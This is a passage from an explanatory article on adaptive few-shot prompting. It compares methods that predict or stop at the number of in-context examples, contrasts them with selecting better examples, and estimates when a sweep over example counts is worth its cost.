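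### A different count for each question

Using the same number of examples for every question in a task may give easy questions too many and hard ones too few. Parry, Ganguly and Chandra (2024), in *In-Context Learning*, take the idea of varying the number from search engines, where a useful document appears at the top of the list for some queries and further down for others. Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2024), in *One size doesn't fit all*, turn this idea into a method that predicts the number of examples for each question.

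To collect training data, the method retrieves the ten most similar examples for each labelled item, runs the language model with the top 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 of them, and records which of the 11 answers were right. A small neural network then learns to predict those 11 results from the item's vector and the labels of its ten neighbours. The labels help because a question is probably easy when all its neighbours have the same label. For a new question, the method uses the number of examples that the network rates most likely to give a right answer.

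These are F1 scores on RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another. The fixed count is the number of examples that did best on separate data.

| Model | No examples | Best fixed count | F1 | Average predicted count | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.9 | 10 | 59.7 | 8.3 | 62.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.0 | 4 | 62.1 | 3.7 | 67.4 |
| Phi-2 | 67.4 | 1 | 72.4 | 1.2 | 74.7 |

The better a model did without examples, the fewer it needed. Across three models and four datasets, predicting the number of examples beat the best fixed number in all 12 cases, by 1 to 11 points. However, the best fixed number was 9 or 10 in 8 of those cases, at or near the top of the range, so a fixed prompt with more examples might have narrowed the gap.

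Chandra and colleagues see room for much larger gains, because a perfect choice of k for each question would have given Llama 2 7B an F1 of 97.8 on RTE with an average of 0.95 examples. Most of that gain is probably luck. RTE questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random, separately for each of the 11 values of k, would be right at least once on 99.95 percent of them. Always choosing the smallest k that worked would take an average of one example. Nobody can predict from the question which random guesses will be right, so the achievable gain is likely to be far smaller.

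Collecting the training data from half of TREC's 5,500 training questions takes about 30,000 calls to the language model. A third of the data was often enough, but a new model needs its own data because different numbers of examples work for it. The method also depends on labelled examples. When the researchers removed the labels from the prompts and trained the predictor on the model's own confidence, Phi-2 did slightly better on RTE with no examples.

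### Stopping when the model seems confident

AdapShot, the method that Ou and colleagues compared with their fixed counts, needs no training. It ranks the stored examples by how strongly the question attends to them, then adds them in batches. After each batch, it asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer and looks at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. It stops when their entropy, a measure of indecision, falls to a threshold:

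H = −p(Yes) log p(Yes) − p(No) log p(No)

To save time, the method checks several batches in one pass, with each check using only the examples before it. In one case from a reading test, the threshold was 0.65. The checks at 4, 8, 12 and 16 examples gave entropies of 0.67, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.67, so the method continued. The checks at 20, 24, 28 and 32 examples gave 0.69, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.65 (just under the threshold). The method stopped at 28, the first count with entropy below the threshold, and the model answered correctly.

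This stopping signal is flawed because entropy is low whenever the model clearly favors either answer, so a firm "No, I'm not confident" also ends the search. It is also unclear how Ou and colleagues calculated the entropy. With natural logarithms, two probabilities that add up to 1 can't have an entropy above 0.693, but the printed values for two of the checks are higher. They may have used base-2 logarithms, or they may not have rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the entropy would also fall when the model favored a response other than yes or no.

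AdapShot saves computation by processing each example once, on its own, and storing the resulting keys and values, the vectors that attention uses. An example stored as if it began the prompt has the wrong position when it comes later. Because rotary encoding represents position as a rotation, the method can correct each key with one more:

key at new position = key at old position, rotated by (new position − old position)

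Without this correction, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.9 to 45.6 percent. The correction restores the positions exactly, but the stored examples still haven't attended to one another as they would in an ordinary prompt.

On Qwen2.5 7B, AdapShot beat every fixed count on all seven tasks. It scored 79.0 percent on SVAMP, compared with 45.6 percent for the best fixed count, and 82.5 percent on QNLI, compared with 78.0 percent. On Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 51.2 percent on QNLI, which is about chance, while a fixed count of 512 examples scored 57.9 percent. A weak model may be unreliable at determining whether it has enough examples.

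It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from adapting the number of examples, because AdapShot also ranks and processes them differently. None of the reported tests kept those changes while holding the number of examples fixed. The cache by itself cut running time by only 2.5 to 10.7 percent, so most of the reported speed-up, which was more than fivefold compared with using 512 examples, probably comes from shorter prompts. The method also needs the model's internal vectors, which providers of closed models don't normally share.

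### Better examples or more of them

All of these methods tune the number of examples, but the same effort may help more if it goes into choosing which examples to use. *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 26 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The examples were questions that the model had already answered correctly, together with its own reasoning.

Their search began with eight random sets of three examples and scored each on about 50 validation questions. It kept the best set, made eight copies, each with one example swapped, and scored those. After four rounds, or 32 runs through the validation questions, it returned the best set found. The table shows average accuracy on separate test questions, in percent.

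| Examples | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 63.1 |
| 1 random | 62.4 | 68.7 |
| 3 random | 66.9 | 71.1 |
| 5 random | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| 10 random | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| 20 random | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| 3 chosen by search | 72.9 | 75.8 |

Using the best number of random examples instead of three added less than a point for either model. Choosing the three examples well added 6.0 points for one model and 4.7 for the other. With half the search budget, PaLM 2 still averaged 71.5 percent.

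These averages use the same number of examples for every task, so they understate what a sweep could achieve by choosing a count for each task. The three chosen examples beat random examples at every count on just over half of the tasks. On the rest, random examples did at least as well at one or more counts.

The advantage was also smaller for a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which averaged 82.4 percent with three chosen examples and 80.4 percent with all the correctly answered ones. Nearly all of that lead came from one task, a puzzle about who is lying, on which the model scored 100 percent with the three chosen examples and 52 percent with the full set. With the rewritten examples in *From Few to Many*, only the Mistral models did better with a selected subset than with the full set. In the one comparable result for a reasoning model, GPT-5.2 did better on geometry with 16 well-ordered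 examples than with 128 in their original order.

The best number of examples depends on which examples are used, so it makes sense to improve the examples first and then test different numbers of them. Long cached prompts need a good fixed set. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) picks the set whose average fine-tuning gradient is closest to that of the whole training set. For the fixed part of their prompts, Golchin and colleagues also tried clustering the expected questions and using the cluster centres to choose examples. Any examples retrieved for a particular question must come after the fixed ones so that the cache can be reused.

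### When a sweep is not worth its cost

The computing is usually cheap. A sweep over the six counts in the invented table above, with five sets of 50-token examples and 500 test items, uses about 16 million input tokens. That costs $33 on Sonnet 5.5, or half as much through Anthropic's slower batch service. With code examples of 880 tokens, the same sweep costs about $550.

Labelling is often the larger expense. The sweep and a confirmation test that can detect a 2-point difference need almost 2,500 labelled items, which take about 20 hours to label at 30 seconds each. If 5 examples do as well as 50 in the sweep, the shorter prompt saves 0.45 cents per question without caching. Recovering the $33 then takes about 7,300 questions, or about 73,000 with caching. For a few hundred questions, checking the doubtful answers by hand would be a better use of the time.

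A full sweep is also of little use when the user has only one or two hundred labelled items, which are too few to distinguish neighbouring counts. The same is true when the model already gets nearly everything right without examples, or when the user expects to replace the model within weeks. In these cases, it is enough to test three prompts: one with no examples, one with about eight balanced examples, and one with as many as the budget allows. This test can still detect a collapse in performance as examples are added or removed, and a difference too small for it to detect would rarely justify a full sweep.
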